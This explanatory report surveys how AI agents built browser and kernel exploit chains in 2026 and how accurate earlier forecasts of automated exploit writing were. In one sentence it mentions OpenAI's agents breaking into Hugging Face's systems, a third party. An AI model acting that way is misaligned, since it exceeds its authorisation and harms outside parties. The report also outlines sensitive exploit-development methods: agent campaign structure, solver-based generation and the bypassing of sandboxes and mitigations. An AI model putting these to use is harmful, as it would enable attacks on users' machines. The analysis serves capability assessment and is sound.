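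Sol Medium and Grok 4.5 got stuck in the second stage, and Pedhapati stopped them. Sol Ultra finished in three days for $1,597, using three flaws whose fixes were public.

In April, Pedhapati had spent most of his 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. Sol Ultra usually got out of them by itself. It still pursued bad ideas, but it dropped them when the evidence turned against them and returned to other possibilities. It also divided the work among 74 sub-agents, copies of the model with their own assignments, which did about 70 per cent of the investigation. The main agent planned, rejected wrong results and combined the remaining findings, whereas people had done much of this at Calif.

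This run fits the nudged row better than any earlier case with a public model does, but it was not a controlled comparison with April. Its three stages followed ExploitBench's scheme and gave the models clear intermediate goals. Two of the three attempts failed.

It also did not get past Chrome's outer sandbox or the operating system's limits on an ordinary user. Hacktron labels the exploit a "full chain" in its results, but all of its stages run in the renderer. Sol Ultra's exploit opened the calculator, which a sandboxed renderer normally cannot do, so the outer sandbox was presumably off during the demonstration.

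XBOW built its chain a few weeks later, using flaws its own team had found to get past both sandboxes. Dolan-Gavitt worked from Sunday 2 August to Friday 7 August with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model. The first flaw was in V8, the second in the code that decodes animated images and the third in the program that handles Chrome's crashes. Together they let a web page run code on a Windows computer outside Chrome's sandboxes, without the victim doing anything more than loading the page.

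Google confirmed the flaws, fixed them and paid $250,000, its first full-chain reward under rules introduced in April. Of all the cases, this one has the best outside evidence that a complete browser chain worked.

XBOW divided the project into parallel campaigns instead of asking one agent for a finished exploit. The campaigns covered a broad search for flaws, memory corruption in V8, escape from the inner sandbox, escape from the outer sandbox, and integration. The agents searched the source code, tested ideas and wrote the exploit stages. People chose the targets and which components to join, supplied context, challenged the agents' results and redirected searches.

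People also designed the exploit so that they could replace one stage without rebuilding the others, and they kept backup routes ready. According to The Hacker News, one version of the chain depended on a flaw that Google turned out to know about already, so the team swapped in another. A criminal might not have needed to replace it, since the flaw would still work until users received the fix.

The agents' work in those six days cost about $40,000, roughly 25 times as much as Hacktron's July run. The difference is not surprising, since XBOW had to find its flaws, cross another sandbox and develop spare parts. The $40,000 excludes salaries and the earlier work. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months.

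Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, the work would have taken a team of four people six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months. Six days is less than a hundredth of that. But the team achieved the six-day result on a later attempt, after months of learning how to run agents against Chrome. The first chain took two months, which may be a better guide to how long a newcomer with the same tools would need, though only if the newcomer also had XBOW's staff.

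### October: five attacks by an unreleased model

OpenAI said in September that experts working with GPT-6 Astra had produced complete chains against a browser and an operating system. On 27 October, Anthropic went further and presented five attacks by an unreleased research model as mostly the model's own work. The Hacker News lists what each one achieved:

- **Chrome:** a web page ran code outside the browser's sandbox on a Mac. In the demonstration, the calculator opened within seconds of the page loading.
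- **Safari:** a malicious website could read data from other sites where the user was signed in, such as email or a bank account.
- **Android:** someone holding a locked, stolen phone could copy photos and other data from it over a USB cable.
- **Windows:** an attacker could keep a server down if it accepted HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol.
- **Linux:** an attacker could remotely take over any server that used a networking feature called multipath TCP.

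The Chrome attack was a full multi-flaw chain that used four flaws and crossed both sandboxes in an unmodified copy of the browser. Anthropic also calls the Safari attack an exploit chain, although it gave access to other sites' data rather than control of the device. Anthropic describes the Android attack as a lock screen bypass.

The Windows and Linux attacks each have one listed vulnerability. The Windows attack gave the attacker no control. The Linux attack took over a server with a single flaw, so it may be the most dangerous of the five where the feature is in use, but it provides little evidence about a model's ability to join flaws together.

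The Chrome chain came out of a much larger search. Anthropic reported 62 Chrome flaws to Google, all rated high or critical, including 13 sandbox escapes. If the model found most of these, it had many candidates for each stage of the chain. A chain is easier to complete when there are several ways past each barrier, which is also why XBOW prepared its backup routes.

It is harder to establish how much people did, because Anthropic mentions "initial prompting" but doesn't break down the human work step by step. The prompt could be one sentence naming a browser, or several pages from a specialist about which components to examine and how to test the results. It is also unclear who decided to combine the four Chrome flaws, a decision that XBOW left to people.

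In its release notes, Google credits some of the Chrome fixes to "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude". This wording describes Claude as the assistant, but it may only reflect how Google credits reports.

Vendors have confirmed that flaws existed. Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for particular fixes, and the Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux fixes appeared between April and October. However, only Anthropic's account supports the claim about autonomy.

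### November: one link made 948 times

A week later, OpenAI published *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which describes a much larger project, an automated pipeline in which "scout" and "analyst" agents look for flaws in the Linux kernel. Later stages check that each flaw is real, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch. In one run, the pipeline confirmed and patched 948 local privilege escalations for $1.2 million.

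*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents wrote a working exploit for each of the 948 flaws, using an unreleased model for security work. *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the average cost at $1,279 per exploit and reports that the system reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in isolated environments before arriving at 948 distinct flaws.

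That average is the cost of the whole run divided by the number of successes, so it includes the cost of unsuccessful searches. Hacktron's $1,597 excludes the cost of the two models that failed.

Each of the 948 exploits gives administrator's rights to someone who can already run programs on the machine. None of them gets an outsider onto it, so each is a link in an exploit chain rather than a full chain. The exploits are also alternatives to one another, and an attacker who has used one needs another only when a patch blocks the first. The eight Windows attacks that Anthropic called full exploit chains in June were links of the same kind.

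Cheap exploits for the last step of a chain still matter. On many servers, a stolen password or a flaw in a website gives an intruder an ordinary user's access, and one of these exploits would complete the attack. They would help less in a browser chain, because Chrome's outer sandbox on Linux cuts the renderer off from much of the kernel, and an attacker in the renderer could not reach many kernel flaws.

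The run is the best evidence so far that a model can produce one kind of link routinely. In ExploitGym's tests in May, GPT-5.5 exploited only 22 of 193 kernel flaws. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the November model could look for flaws that suited it, while GPT-5.5 was given its flaws. Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the 948 flaws were under public discussion. OpenAI also reports that the run produced some new exploitation techniques.

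OpenAI calls its pipeline autonomous, so the run is in the one-prompt row, but people designed the stages beforehand. XBOW's researcher decided from day to day which results to reject and what to try next. The checking and assessment stages of OpenAI's pipeline did some of that work, in the same way for every flaw. Using the same process each time is practical when the goal is always administrator's rights on Linux. A browser chain, however, requires a different kind of exploit at every barrier, and the exploits have to work together.

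### The cases compared

People did less in the later cases, but the tasks also changed. In July, Sol Ultra needed only limited nudges, but it had public patches and stopped at the renderer. In August, the same family of models had to find unknown flaws and cross the outer sandbox, and XBOW's people redirected searches and chose which pieces to join. Their help may have been necessary, or it may just have been quicker. XBOW has not described a run of the same project without them, so its account doesn't show which.

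Google's payments to XBOW and Calif are good evidence that the flaws were real, but not of who did the work. On that question, the companies' interests affect how much weight their accounts deserve. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models, XBOW sells security testing by AI, and Hacktron has a partnership with OpenAI, so all four benefit if the models look capable. Calif gave people the most credit, and its researchers make their living from the skills they say are still necessary.

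The table gives model charges only, without staff time.

| Case | Flaws supplied or found | Defences | Human role | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacktron, April | Two, already public; a person picked both | Inner sandbox on, no outer sandbox | Between expert-led and directed | About a week, with 20 hours of guidance | $2,283 |
| Calif, March to June | Five, found by people and models together | Inner sandbox on; chain ended in the restricted GPU process | Between expert-led and directed | Three months, three people part-time | — |
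| Hacktron, July | Three, which the model picked from public fixes | Inner sandbox on, outer sandbox not crossed | Nudged | Three days | $1,597 |
| XBOW, August | Three unknown flaws, found by agents under direction | Both sandboxes on | Directed | Six days, after months of preparation | About $40,000 |
| Anthropic, October (Chrome only) | Four, found by the model | Both sandboxes on | Nudged or one prompt | "Past few months" for all five attacks | — |
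| OpenAI, November | 948 separate flaws, found by agents | Attacker starts as an ordinary user on the machine | One prompt, in a pipeline designed by people | One run | $1.2 million, or about $1,279 each |

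## How accurate were earlier forecasts that exploit writing would be automated?

Long before language models existed, researchers announced that computers could write exploits. Forecasts from 2008 and 2011 were many years too early because they were based on tests of simple flaws with few defences. In 2025, some observers made the opposite mistake by expecting the failures of current models to last longer than they did.

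David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote two of the early papers, co-founded the company that won the US government's 2016 contest for automated hacking systems, and co-wrote ExploitBench ten years later.

### Exploits from patches, 2008

When a vendor fixes a flaw, the patch often adds a check that rejects dangerous input. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, used these checks to attack copies of a program that nobody had updated yet. Their method had three steps:

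1. Compare the old and new versions of the program to find the added checks.
2. Write the conditions for reaching a check and failing it as a formula, and give the formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy it.
3. Run the resulting input on the old version and watch for unsafe behaviour.

Suppose a program adds 2 to a number from the user and reserves memory for the sum, in bytes. If the program uses 32-bit numbers, an input of 2³² − 2 makes the sum wrap around to zero, so the program reserves no memory for the data it then writes. The patch checks that the sum is larger than the original number. A solver that searches for a number that fails this check will find a dangerous input.

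The method worked on five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes. Brumley and colleagues concluded that defenders should assume anyone who has received a patch also has an exploit. But they counted any input that made a program behave unsafely as an exploit, even if it only caused a crash.

Errata Security, a firm that regularly turned patches into exploits by hand, objected to that definition in its 2008 blog post *Automatic patch-based exploit generation*. It divided the work into five steps: finding what changed, working out which inputs trigger the flaw, getting such an input to the faulty code from outside, using the flaw to take control, and adapting the exploit to different versions of the target. The new method automated only the second step, which rarely took an expert more than a couple of minutes.

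Errata Security was right that the method would not save attackers much time. Mythos Preview produced working exploits from Windows patches 18 years after the original forecast. But the warning about patches was sound. Errata Security already expected someone to have a working exploit within 24 hours of the patch for a major flaw, because specialists were doing the work themselves.

### Exploits from a solver, 2009 to 2011

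The next systems aimed to take control of the target program. Heelan (2009), in *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia*, announced a master's thesis on generating exploits that do this. He started with an input that crashed the program and wrote that input's path through the code as a formula. He then added a condition describing a successful exploit and used a solver to search for an input that satisfied both the formula and the condition.

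*AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha, Brumley and colleagues, 2011) also automated the search for the flaw. The system explored a program's source code until it found a flaw, ran the program to learn its memory layout, and used a solver to find an input that would insert the attacker's code and make the program run it. It produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, in under two minutes on average, and two of the exploits used previously unreported flaws. Ten needed no hints, but for the other six a person supplied part of the input, such as the "@" sign in an email address.

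All 16 exploits used one of two simple kinds of flaw. Most were stack overflows, in which a program writes too much data into a buffer and overwrites a nearby address that determines which code the processor runs next. Two were format-string flaws, in which a program treats the user's text as formatting instructions. Avgerinos and colleagues did not try to defeat address randomisation or the mitigation that stops the processor from running data as code, although both were already common.

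The 2011 paper still drew broad conclusions. It called the belief that untrained attackers would struggle to create zero-day exploits unfounded, a question that remains in dispute in 2026. It also described handling heap overflows as a "straight-forward extension". The heap is memory that a program reserves and releases as it runs, so what lies next to a buffer depends on what the program has done before. Heelan's doctoral thesis, finished around 2020, still called the automatic exploitation of heap overflows in language interpreters "a largely open problem". Interpreters are harder targets than the programs in the 2011 paper, but the extension was evidently not straightforward.

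Some specialists had objected before the paper appeared. In a 2010 mailing-list discussion, *Automatic Exploitation Paper Peer Review*, security researcher Julien Vanegue praised the formal work but pointed out that exploitation is much more than producing an input that crashes a program. If a crash were enough, a fuzzer, which finds crashes with random inputs, would almost count as an exploit generator. His 2014 talk, *The Automated Exploitation Grand Challenge*, listed eleven central problems that researchers would have to solve before they could automate exploits against modern mitigations. He noted that most research until then had switched the mitigations off or kept them very limited.

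### Machines against machines, 2016

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the state of the art in a contest called the Cyber Grand Challenge. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that the field narrowed from more than 100 entrants to seven finalists. Without human help, the finalists' machines had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploit them on rivals' copies and repair their own copies. Mayhem, built by Brumley's company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

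DARPA had written an operating system for the contest. Programs on it could make only seven system calls and had no files. Team Shellphish, whose machine came third, wrote in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that many of its members thought this simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

Mayhem then entered a contest against 14 of the world's best human teams and finished last, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555. It finished close behind the second-to-last team and had been ahead of some teams for two of the three days.

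Just before the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final, Brumley wrote in ForAllSecure's *Why CGC Matters to Me*, "Maybe in 20 years we'll beat the best humans." He reasoned that computers had taken more than 30 years to beat the best chess players and that security was far harder. Ten years later, his estimate of about 2036 looks slow. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a V8 flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, who built ExploitBench with Brumley, had discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. But one exploit doesn't show that machines beat the best people in general, and GPT-6 Astra solved nothing in Irregular's hardest category.

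### Why these systems never reached a browser

Cost did not hold back automated exploit writing. Brumley describes a study in which Mayhem examined 37,391 Linux programs, found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that opened a command shell, at $21 per exploit. OpenAI's exploits in November 2026 cost about 60 times as much because they targeted kernels rather than individual programs.

In a post about his doctoral thesis, *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, Heelan blames the assumption that a crashing input can be turned into an exploit in one step. His own 2009 work shared it, as did every later system he knew of, including those in DARPA's contest. A human exploit developer usually discards most of that input once they understand the flaw, then writes a program in several stages that uses the flaw as one component.

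In 2016, Heelan reviewed the field and found no system that built primitives, dealt with address randomisation, or attacked browsers or kernels. More computing time could not fill these gaps, because the formula given to the solver described only the path to the crash, not how to leak an address or arrange the heap beforehand.

In *Gollum* (2019), Heelan guessed that exploit generators driven by fuzzing would predominate within a couple of years. They did not, and language models later did most of what he had hoped for. He also proposed splitting exploit writing into stages and having a person complete any stage that software could not. The idea of separate stages has held up better than his forecast, and XBOW's Chrome chain was built that way.

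### Forecasts about AI, 2018 to 2025

In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a widely read report by 26 researchers, warned about criminals, terrorists and governments using AI. BusinessTech's *The next 5 years could be very bleak* lists one of the report's scenarios as "automation of vulnerability discovery".

Sources differ on the period the forecast covered. NDTV reported that the study covered plausible developments within five years, but one of its co-authors spoke of five to ten years in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. AI was not building exploits for hardened targets in early 2023, five years after the study, but it was by 2026, within ten years. The forecast was therefore too early by NDTV's account and correct by the co-author's. Even a scenario that never happens may have been plausible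 when the study described it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a forecast with clearer dates in January 2024. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, it expected that over the next two years AI would make exploit development more efficient but the work would still rely on human expertise. The forecast was right. In early 2026, the best published result was still Opus 4.6's two exploits for a cut-down Firefox. The same forecast over three years would have been much more doubtful.

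The centre's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The exploit chains of 2026 do not contradict that, because building a chain is only part of an attack. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a third party's systems, comes closest to a counterexample, but whether it counts as one depends on what "advanced" means.

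Between February and April 2025 the security firm Forescout tested more than 50 models on two small exploit-writing tasks, a stack overflow and a format-string flaw. Avgerinos and colleagues had exploited both kinds of flaw automatically in 2011, yet 66 per cent of the models failed the first task and 93 per cent failed the second or never reached it. Forescout concluded that models were "still far" from writing working exploits on their own, but warned that this might soon change.

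About a year later, Mythos Preview was writing browser exploits. Forescout's failure rates combined results from leading commercial models, small downloadable ones and chatbots that criminals advertise, but an attacker needs only one good model. Three commercial models had solved the harder task with help, and tasks that were difficult in February had become more feasible by April. Both facts were better guides to the following year than the 93 per cent failure rate.

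Heelan was more cautious about what his own results implied. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, he reported that OpenAI's o3 model found a known flaw in Linux's file-sharing code in 8 of 100 runs, and then found a new one. He told expert exploit developers that the machines "aren't about to replace you" but could make them much more productive. That forecast held for a while, since experts were still directing the work at XBOW more than a year later, but he gave no date by which to check it.

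Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron made even vaguer predictions in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025). They expected the most skilled people to keep an edge "for now" and AI agents to excel "eventually" in speed, scale, scope and sophistication. They called their predictions speculation.

### Anthropic's forecasts of 2026

On 6 March 2026, when Opus 4.6 could exploit Firefox only with the sandbox removed, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that models were better at finding flaws than exploiting them, but that this gap was unlikely to last "very long". About a month later, Anthropic described a browser exploit in which Mythos Preview chained four flaws.

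The forecast was right, but Anthropic was predicting its own products and presumably knew something about the next one. It also told developers to use the remaining time to secure their software, and the date when outsiders got the ability matters more for that purpose. XBOW built its full Chrome chain with a commercially available model in August, so by that measure the delay was five months.

On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected "Mythos-level models" to be widely available in 6 to 12 months, between 22 November 2026 and 22 May 2027. Models of roughly that strength were on sale before that period began. XBOW's chain is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, scored higher than Mythos Preview on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, though the test conditions differed.

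Safeguards still keep ordinary customers from doing much of this work. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, would remove that obstacle, but in May the open-weight models GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. If "widely available" includes people whom OpenAI and Anthropic would turn away, the forecast will be correct only if an open-weight model closes that gap by May 2027.

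### The scorecard

| Forecast | Expected | By when | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brumley and colleagues, 2008 | Software turns patches into exploits | Already practical | Working Windows exploits in 2026 | Too early |
| Errata Security, 2008 | The new method saves attackers little time | No date | Specialists went on doing the work | Right |
| Avgerinos and colleagues, 2011 | Heap overflows are an easy next step | No date | Largely unsolved in interpreters around 2020 | Too early |
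| ForAllSecure, 2016 | Machines may beat the best people | About 2036 | Models build browser chains, often with expert direction | Open, probably too late |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | AI plausibly automates the search for flaws | 2023, or 2023 to 2028 | Happened after 2023 | Depends on the date |
| Heelan, 2019 | Fuzzing drives exploit generation | About 2021 | Language models took over | Wrong method |
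| National Cyber Security Centre, 2024 | Exploit development still relies on experts | About January 2026 | It did | Right |
| Forescout, 2025 | Unaided exploit writing is still far off | No date | Browser exploits about a year later | Too late |
| Heelan, 2025 | Experts are not about to be replaced | No date | Experts still directing some projects | Too vague |
| National Cyber Security Centre, 2025 | No fully automated advanced attacks | 2027 | No clear case | Likely to hold |
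| Schneier on Security, 2025 | AI eventually excels at hacking | No date | — | Too vague |
| Ben Asher and colleagues, March 2026 | Exploitation soon catches up with discovery | "Very long" is unlikely | One month at Anthropic, five outside | Right |
| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | Mythos-level models widely available | November 2026 to May 2027 | On sale early, with safeguards | Early or open |

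The forecasts that predicted automation too early all extrapolated from an easier version of the problem to a harder one, either from crashing a program to controlling it or from exploiting the stack to exploiting the heap. Forescout's forecast predicted it too late because it treated the average failure rate of the models available at the time as a sign of how far the best models had to improve.

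In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected growth to level off "eventually" in the simulated sums its models could steal from smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency), which had been doubling repeatedly. According to Cheng and colleagues, the doubling had sped up by May 2026. This does not disprove the forecast, because "eventually" sets no deadline.

### Is the record a reason for doubt?

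The scorecard gives little support to the sceptical argument that people announcing automatic exploit writing have usually been wrong since 2008 and so are probably wrong again. Some of the people who expected slow progress were wrong too. The two forecasts that were clearly too early both came from Brumley's group and failed for similar reasons, so they are weaker evidence than two independent failures would be.

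Those reasons were also specific to solvers. A solver had to find the whole exploit as the answer to one formula, while a language model can write a piece, test it, read the error and try something else. Heelan judged in 2025 that language models were far closer to a human code auditor than to fuzzers or solver-based tools. The failures of solvers are therefore weak evidence of what language models will fail at.

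The record does justify a narrower doubt about whether results on easy targets carry over to well-defended ones. Most of the exploits that models wrote for ExploitGym stopped working when Wang and colleagues turned the defences on, and Hacktron's "full chain" of July 2026 got no further than the renderer. Concluding from either result that AI could take over a fully protected machine would repeat the mistake made in 2011.

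Errata Security's 2008 objection held up because it identified the steps that software could not yet do. Ordinary tools at the time handled the first of its five steps, and by 2026 models had done the next three against both Windows and Chrome. Much less published evidence exists on the fifth step, which is making an exploit work across the many versions and setups that real victims use.

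## What do experts now predict, and where do they disagree?

Specialists now largely agree that AI agents will do more of the work of writing exploits. In early 2026 Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, predicted that agents would soon do most of that work. He spent a week asking veteran researchers about the idea, and he reports in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that none of them disputed the direction, but they did dispute how easy the change would be and how far it would go.

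The wider field is divided in much the same way. Some people expect that anyone who can pay for enough computing will be able to get exploits. Others think experts will still make the important decisions, or that the published results are less impressive than they look.

### Heelan's case for industrialised exploits

The most careful argument that a shortage of specialists will stop limiting exploit development is *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026), published on 18 January 2026, before Mythos Preview. Heelan predicted that a group's ability to develop exploits would soon depend on how many tokens it could use, not how many hackers it employed. AI companies charge for tokens, which are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

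Heelan thinks a task can become "industrialised" in this sense only if it meets two conditions. An agent must be able to search for a solution without help, which requires an environment to work in, suitable tools and enough ability that extra spending lets it explore new possibilities. A program must also be able to check the answer quickly and accurately, with no person involved.

Exploit development meets both conditions well. Attackers can install the target software on their own computers and experiment as often as they like. Checking is easy because an exploit lets someone do a thing that should be impossible, and a program can detect whether it happened. In one of Heelan's tests, the exploit ran inside a JavaScript interpreter that normally can't open network connections or start other programs. The checking program waited for a connection, and if one arrived, the exploit had worked.

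Heelan asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit a zero-day flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. An AI agent he had built found the flaw. He set six scenarios with various modern mitigations switched on, and goals that included opening a command shell, writing a file and connecting to an attacker's server. He also imposed restrictions, such as forbidding exploits that relied on fixed memory positions. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

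Most of the solutions took less than an hour. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. In the hardest scenario, the exploit had to write a given text to a file, but Heelan had removed all of QuickJS's file-handling functions. Address randomisation was on, along with several defences against redirecting a program and a sandbox that blocked command shells. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens. The successful run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents working alongside it.

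Heelan cautioned that the agents' success on QuickJS made success on a browser likely but did not prove it, because QuickJS has about a tenth of the code of the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. He also noted that the agents used known gaps in the mitigations, as human exploit developers usually do, and did not find a new, general way to break any of them.

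He was less sure about the parts of an attack that happen inside a victim's network. An agent can fail thousands of times on its own copy of a program, but one wrong move in a live network may alert the defenders and end the operation. He suggested that an early sign of progress there would be companies selling AI agents to replace the engineers who keep large online services running. Those engineers can also lose everything with one mistake, such as deleting the main database.

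Heelan asked AI companies to attack real, difficult targets and publish what they spent, even if they got no exploits. OpenAI's Linux project in November was close to what he wanted, and its 948 exploits for $1.2 million strongly support his forecast for one kind of target. The tests on V8 also support it, but spending is the limit only for people who have a good enough model, as Heelan's condition about ability implies. Failed runs on ExploitBench mostly stopped before using all their turns, and in Hacktron's July experiment GPT-5.6 Sol on its Medium setting kept retrying approaches that had already failed. More tokens would probably not have helped in either case.

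### Others who expect expertise to become cheap

Ptacek's forecast covers more kinds of software. He argues that most programs have been protected by a shortage of attention from elite exploit developers at least as much as by good engineering. The few people able to build difficult exploits focused on browsers and phones, where the rewards were highest, and left routers, printers and hospital databases alone. He expects agents to end this shortage because they have learned the published techniques, can test every attempt and never get bored.

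Ptacek predicted that "Agents will generate full-chain exploits, and they will do so soon." Within months, XBOW and Anthropic had done it against Chrome. But his evidence was mostly about finding flaws. He described how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran a simple script that asked Opus 4.6 to look for a vulnerability starting from each file of a program, then asked it to verify its own reports. Nearly all of them held up. For chains, he relied on the argument that an agent facing a stack of sandboxes and other barriers is solving the same problem several times. ExploitBench suggests otherwise, at least for the models of that spring, most of which got no further than V8's inner sandbox.

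Mathias Payer, a university researcher in software security, took a similar view on 20 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes four agents working in sequence. One lists possible flaws, and the others look for a way to reach each flaw, trigger it and turn the crash into an exploit. The agents can keep improving an exploit from feedback, so Payer thinks they make "tedious mitigations useless", meaning defences that mainly slow an attacker down. He expects exploits to become a cheap commodity and the market for them to collapse. Google still paid $250,000 for XBOW's chain from August, although a vendor's reward is only a rough guide to what other buyers would pay.

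Hacktron's Pedhapati used the strongest wording, declaring in July that exploit development, as the field knows it, is dead for anyone who can afford to run a model of GPT-5.6's level for long enough. His reasoning is close to Heelan's. Exploits have many measurable intermediate steps, so an agent can keep useful results, discard failures and continue. Hacktron's three-day run impressed him partly because the model stayed on course while its software repeatedly condensed its working memory. The software did this 33 times for the main agent, removing about 93 per cent of the active text on average, and the agent recovered the details from notes, scripts and logs it had saved.

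Despite the word "dead", Pedhapati expects professional exploit developers to remain relevant. He predicts that they will explore possibilities with the model while it does most of the labour, and writes that the judgment "stays human". Hacktron has an interest in the strong version of the claim because of its partnership with OpenAI, while Ptacek and Payer have no obvious product to sell.

### Those who expect people to keep the decisions

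Pedhapati's view is therefore close to that of Calif, whose researchers describe the human as the captain and AI as the steering wheel. In July, Calif rejected both the view that AI can already do everything unaided and the view that it is nowhere near human ability. It expects the best researchers to be those who direct AI well.

Calif thinks people are still better than AI models at choosing which information deserves attention, judging individual exploits from experience, and reasoning at length across many layers of a system. This view is based on three months with that spring's models, and parts of it may already be out of date. Sol Ultra's run in July required long reasoning across several parts of V8, and the main agent itself chose which lines of investigation to pursue.

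XBOW divided the work similarly in August, with people picking targets and deciding which pieces to join. Dolan-Gavitt does not predict that this arrangement will last, and he writes that the speed of change is challenging even for his own team. XBOW sells AI-driven security testing, so it gains from looking fast, but also from making its staff look important.

More independent support comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Its *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (October 2026) compares human-guided and autonomous AI attacks on live targets. Both approaches reduced, but did not eliminate, the expertise an attacker needed. The autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive, while human-guided attacks could be quieter. Attacking a live system is different from building a browser chain on one's own machine, so these results bear more on Heelan's doubts about live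 networks than on his main forecast.

Kara Sprague runs HackerOne, which organises programmes that pay outside hackers for reporting flaws, so its business depends on those hackers. Sprague (2026) argued in July, in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, that if everyone searches with the same few models, everyone will have the same blind spots, and people will be needed to find what the models miss. She defended human hackers again in November, in an interview with Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*.

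Her premise is plausible, but it can also support the opposite conclusion about risk. Timothée Chauvin, who worked with Epoch AI on its study of Mythos Preview, points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that attackers and defenders using the same model would tend to find the same flaws. This favours defenders, who can then fix the flaws that attackers are about to find.

### The doubters

In the spring of 2026, an exploit developer commenting on Calif's blog compared AI's exploits to human work from the 1990s. The developer found AI useful for chores such as maintaining old exploits, but called it "snake oil" to claim that AI would soon produce full iOS and Chrome chains consistently and without researchers. The reply on the blog was to wait for more disclosures. By the end of the summer, the comparison with the 1990s no longer held, since Calif's and XBOW's targets had modern defences.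 The objection about consistency and independence has held up better, because XBOW's people directed its agents throughout, and neither XBOW's chain nor any of Anthropic's five attacks took control of an iPhone.

Another complaint that spring was that outsiders couldn't tell what humans had contributed. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a critic who accepted some of Anthropic's results but found the test conditions and the human role unclear. The same complaint applies to Anthropic's October account.

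The charge of hype is weaker for exploit writing. Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests into one index and estimated in June that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90 per cent confidence interval: three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws, because companies had also started spending far more on the search. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had been accused of alarmism over Mythos. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, also from June, he put himself at "50/50" on the question.

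Later in 2026, people questioned the novelty and importance of AI's exploits more than whether they worked. Around August, the security firm Root Evidence accepted in *AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher* that AI would become very good at finding exploitable bugs. But it doubted that AI would reliably discover entirely new attack techniques, or at least that it would do so before people did. One of the veterans Ptacek consulted said that many exploit techniques have never been written down, so models may not have learned them.

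By contrast, the security vendor depthfirst predicts in *Cybersecurity's ChatGPT Moment*, from about May, that models will discover new classes of attack within 24 months. It gives the example of Spectre, an attack that uses small timing differences inside a processor to reveal secrets. This is one of the few forecasts in the field with both a deadline and a fairly clear standard, although people could argue at length over whether a technique was really new.

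Around July, *The Myths of Mythos*, from the policy institute CEPA, argued that Anthropic's model lowers the cost of work that the major intelligence powers could probably do already. CEPA attributed some of the alarm to a public relations campaign aimed at winning favourable regulation. Intelligence agencies keep their abilities secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether they could already do this work. Even if CEPA is right, the lower cost matters a great deal to attackers who don't have an intelligence agency's staff.

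Other critics accept the technical results but think exploits get too much attention. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec called Mythos "legitimately impressive" in April, but complained in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (Elze, 2026) that the industry was forgetting how organisations actually get compromised. Washington Technology (2026) highlighted an admission in an otherwise alarmed industry briefing that faster exploitation had not yet brought a proportional increase in harm. Most of the worst recent incidents involved stolen credentials, deception or tampering with suppliers' software.

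Anthropic partly agrees. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) calls exploit development at scale a danger but says the risk is "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", the whole sequence of steps in an attack. The report's evidence is misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, all of it with Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, so it can't show what attackers would do with a model as strong as Mythos. CyberScoop reports that the cases include an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates, and that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals.

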